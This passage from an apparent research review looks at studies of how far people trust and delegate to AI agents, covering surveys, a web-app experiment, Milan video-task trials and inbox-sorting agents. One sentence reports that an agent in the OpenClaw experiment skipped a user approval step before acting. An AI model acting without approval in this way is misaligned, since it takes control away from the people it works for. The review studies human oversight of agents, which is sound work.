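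Trust had by far the strongest link to how much automation people wanted. Someone who trusts an agent two points more than another person would want almost a full point more automation. But the survey measured both at the same moment, so it can't show whether trust or the desire for automation came first. A person who hates dealing with customer service may want an agent to do it, and then decide that the agent is trustworthy enough.

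Despite the privacy result, people did consider privacy. They were clearly more concerned about it for mental health and finance than for learning or creative work. If concern about privacy lowers people's trust, and lower trust makes them want less automation, the calculation will count this as an effect of trust. The survey also left out anyone who had never used AI, which would include people who avoid it to protect their privacy.

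Wheeler and colleagues also asked how far people thought each agent would serve its provider's business goals instead of their own needs, but did not report the answers or include them among the factors above. The survey therefore does not show whether this suspicion makes people less willing to delegate, although it is the attitude that matters most for an agent that serves both its provider and its user.

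In 66% of 2,156 usable answers written in their own words, people wanted the AI to assist. In 48% they wanted it to carry out the task, and in 26% they wanted both. The researchers call this combination "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any.

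But people explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 9% of the answers. By contrast, all 20 students in the OpenClaw experiment objected when the agent skipped this step. People may not think to ask for a veto until an agent acts without one. If so, they are even less likely to ask for a list of what the agent has hidden.

### What people do with an assistant

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) studied how people delegate in practice by recording 73 undergraduates as they used a web application. The students had 16 tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Twenty-three worked without an AI assistant, 25 could use one if they liked, and 25 were told to rely on it as much as possible.

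A student could type a request, and the assistant would carry it out in the application. The screen then jumped to the page the assistant had changed, so the student could check the result.

The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations. Reading a record changes nothing, while deleting one can destroy data. The results for the 50 students with an assistant did not follow that order:

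| Operation | Average chat messages per task |
|---|---|
| Read | 0.39 |
| Delete | 0.39 |
| Create | 0.35 |
| Update | 0.25 |

The differences could be due to chance. Differences between students were much larger. The researchers measured them as

share due to the person = variation between people / total variation

and got 0.50, so about half the variation in use came from who the student was. Some students with instructions to rely on the assistant rarely or never did, while others used it for many tasks.

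Dizon and colleagues suggest that people may differ in a general tendency to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust. They also watched each student only once, so typing speed or mood could explain the same pattern.

The researchers consider the result on risk inconclusive. A count of messages can't distinguish a student who deletes a user with one careless request from one who asks careful questions first. The students were working in an application built for the experiment, where deleting the wrong account would probably have had no consequences for them. This is weak evidence that people will let an agent delete their own mail, but it suggests that designers shouldn't rely on users to be careful. The researchers recommend previews, confirmation steps and reversible operations whenever the assistant acts.

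*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured trust and delegation together. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each answered seven questions about short videos, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer supposedly from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose how they would use it for a similar task in future.

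In 59% of cases they chose to use the AI but verify its work, in 29% they rejected its help, and in only 12% they delegated fully. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept some control in 79% of cases. When they rated it at 2 or below, they delegated fully in only 3 of 392 cases.

Trust still made a large difference. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Someone who would otherwise have a 5% chance of delegating fully would have about a 44% chance, though anything from 27% to 62% is plausible.

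The participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even at the same level of trust. The odds rose by 22% with each video, which compounds to

1.22⁶ ≈ 3.3

between the first video and the seventh. The reason might be familiarity or fatigue, and Chiatti and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. But it resembles what Siegler did over several weeks, and it suggests that people can hand over more without coming to think any better of the system.

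Some participants also saw an editable diagram of what the AI thought was happening in the video. They seemed more willing to delegate, but their choices did not match their trust any more closely. The groups were small and uneven, so this is only weak evidence that giving people something to inspect can encourage them to delegate without making them better at deciding when to do so.

All these choices were about an imaginary future task. To study real ones, Chiatti and colleagues propose recording a "delegation trace" as people work. It would record how much of the task the person hands over, how they check the result, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They have not yet tested the idea.

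For an inbox, a trace could record how much mail the agent hides, how often the owner opens the hidden folder, and how often the owner retrieves a message from it. This would show better than a questionnaire whether people like Siegler have stopped checking. But an owner who never opens the folder will retrieve nothing, even if the agent has hidden messages by mistake.

### Why stated caution and behaviour differ

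People in these studies sound more careful than they act, but nobody measured both what people said and what they did in the same group. The survey respondents, the web application's users and the Milan students also had very different tasks. Three explanations for the gap seem plausible.

Two of the studies used hypothetical tasks. People asked to imagine an agent booking an appointment can easily imagine it booking the wrong one, and saying they would check takes no effort. The web application had the opposite bias, because the tasks were real but mistakes hardly mattered. In an inbox, the tasks are real and mistakes have consequences, so people will probably check it less than they say they would, but be more careful with it than the students were with someone else's posts.

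People also delegate to save effort. Students instructed to use the assistant made about 6 clicks per task, compared with 10 for students without instructions, which saved them nearly 70 clicks over 16 tasks. They didn't save a detectable amount of time, so people may delegate because it feels easier rather than because it is faster.

Checking takes away much of that saving, especially for some tasks. Reading a drafted reply is usually quicker than writing one, but checking a message the agent has hidden means reading it, which is the work the user had delegated. "Use with verification", the most popular answer in Milan, is therefore hard to keep up for sorting. Siegler was doing the job twice while he checked his inbox alongside the agents, and unsurprisingly he stopped.

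Habit is the third explanation. If half of a group hands over everything and the other half nothing, the average person appears to want a moderate amount of help, although nobody does. The web application's users weren't that extreme, but they differed enough that an average would describe few of them well. An agent that suits the average survey respondent may check in too often for one owner and too rarely for another.

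### Earlier predictions and the missing test

The evidence only loosely fits the prediction that people will hand over sorting more readily than actions. Siegler did so, and survey respondents wanted to approve some actions first, but the web application's users seemed about as willing to delegate deleting as reading.

The capability–personalization framework predicted that people would resist an agent's priority judgments because the task needs tailoring, but Siegler resisted only at first. This fits the more optimistic reading that reluctance fades as an agent shows that it knows its owner, though one enthusiast's experience is weak evidence for it. The high score for communication is also weak evidence, because translating a document needs far less tailoring than deciding which friend to answer first.

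Trust and reliance diverged, as expected. The Milan students often planned to verify an AI they trusted, and they became more willing to delegate during the session although their trust showed no such trend. Siegler's decision to stop checking is consistent with automation complacency, but it would also be sensible if the agents were as good as he believes.

Nobody has yet tested whether people are more willing to use these agents when they can make small changes, as they were with forecasts. Muse's users can adjust its permissions and tell it to forget things, but a test would need a comparison group without these controls.

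The predictions about hidden misses also remain untested. Survey respondents judged descriptions of tasks without seeing an agent succeed or fail. The web application showed its users the result of each request, and the Milan students had watched the video before they saw the AI's answer. None of them had to decide how far to trust an agent whose mistakes they couldn't see, so these studies can't show whether owners will trust such an agent too much or how they will react when they discover a miss.

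An experiment could test, with little harm, whether discovering one miss is enough to make people check what their agent hides again, and for how long. Researchers could recruit people who already use a personal agent and, with their consent, have it hide a few emails containing $20 vouchers over three months. They would tell half of the owners about the first missed voucher after a month and the other half only at the end, then compare how often the two groups opened their hidden mail.
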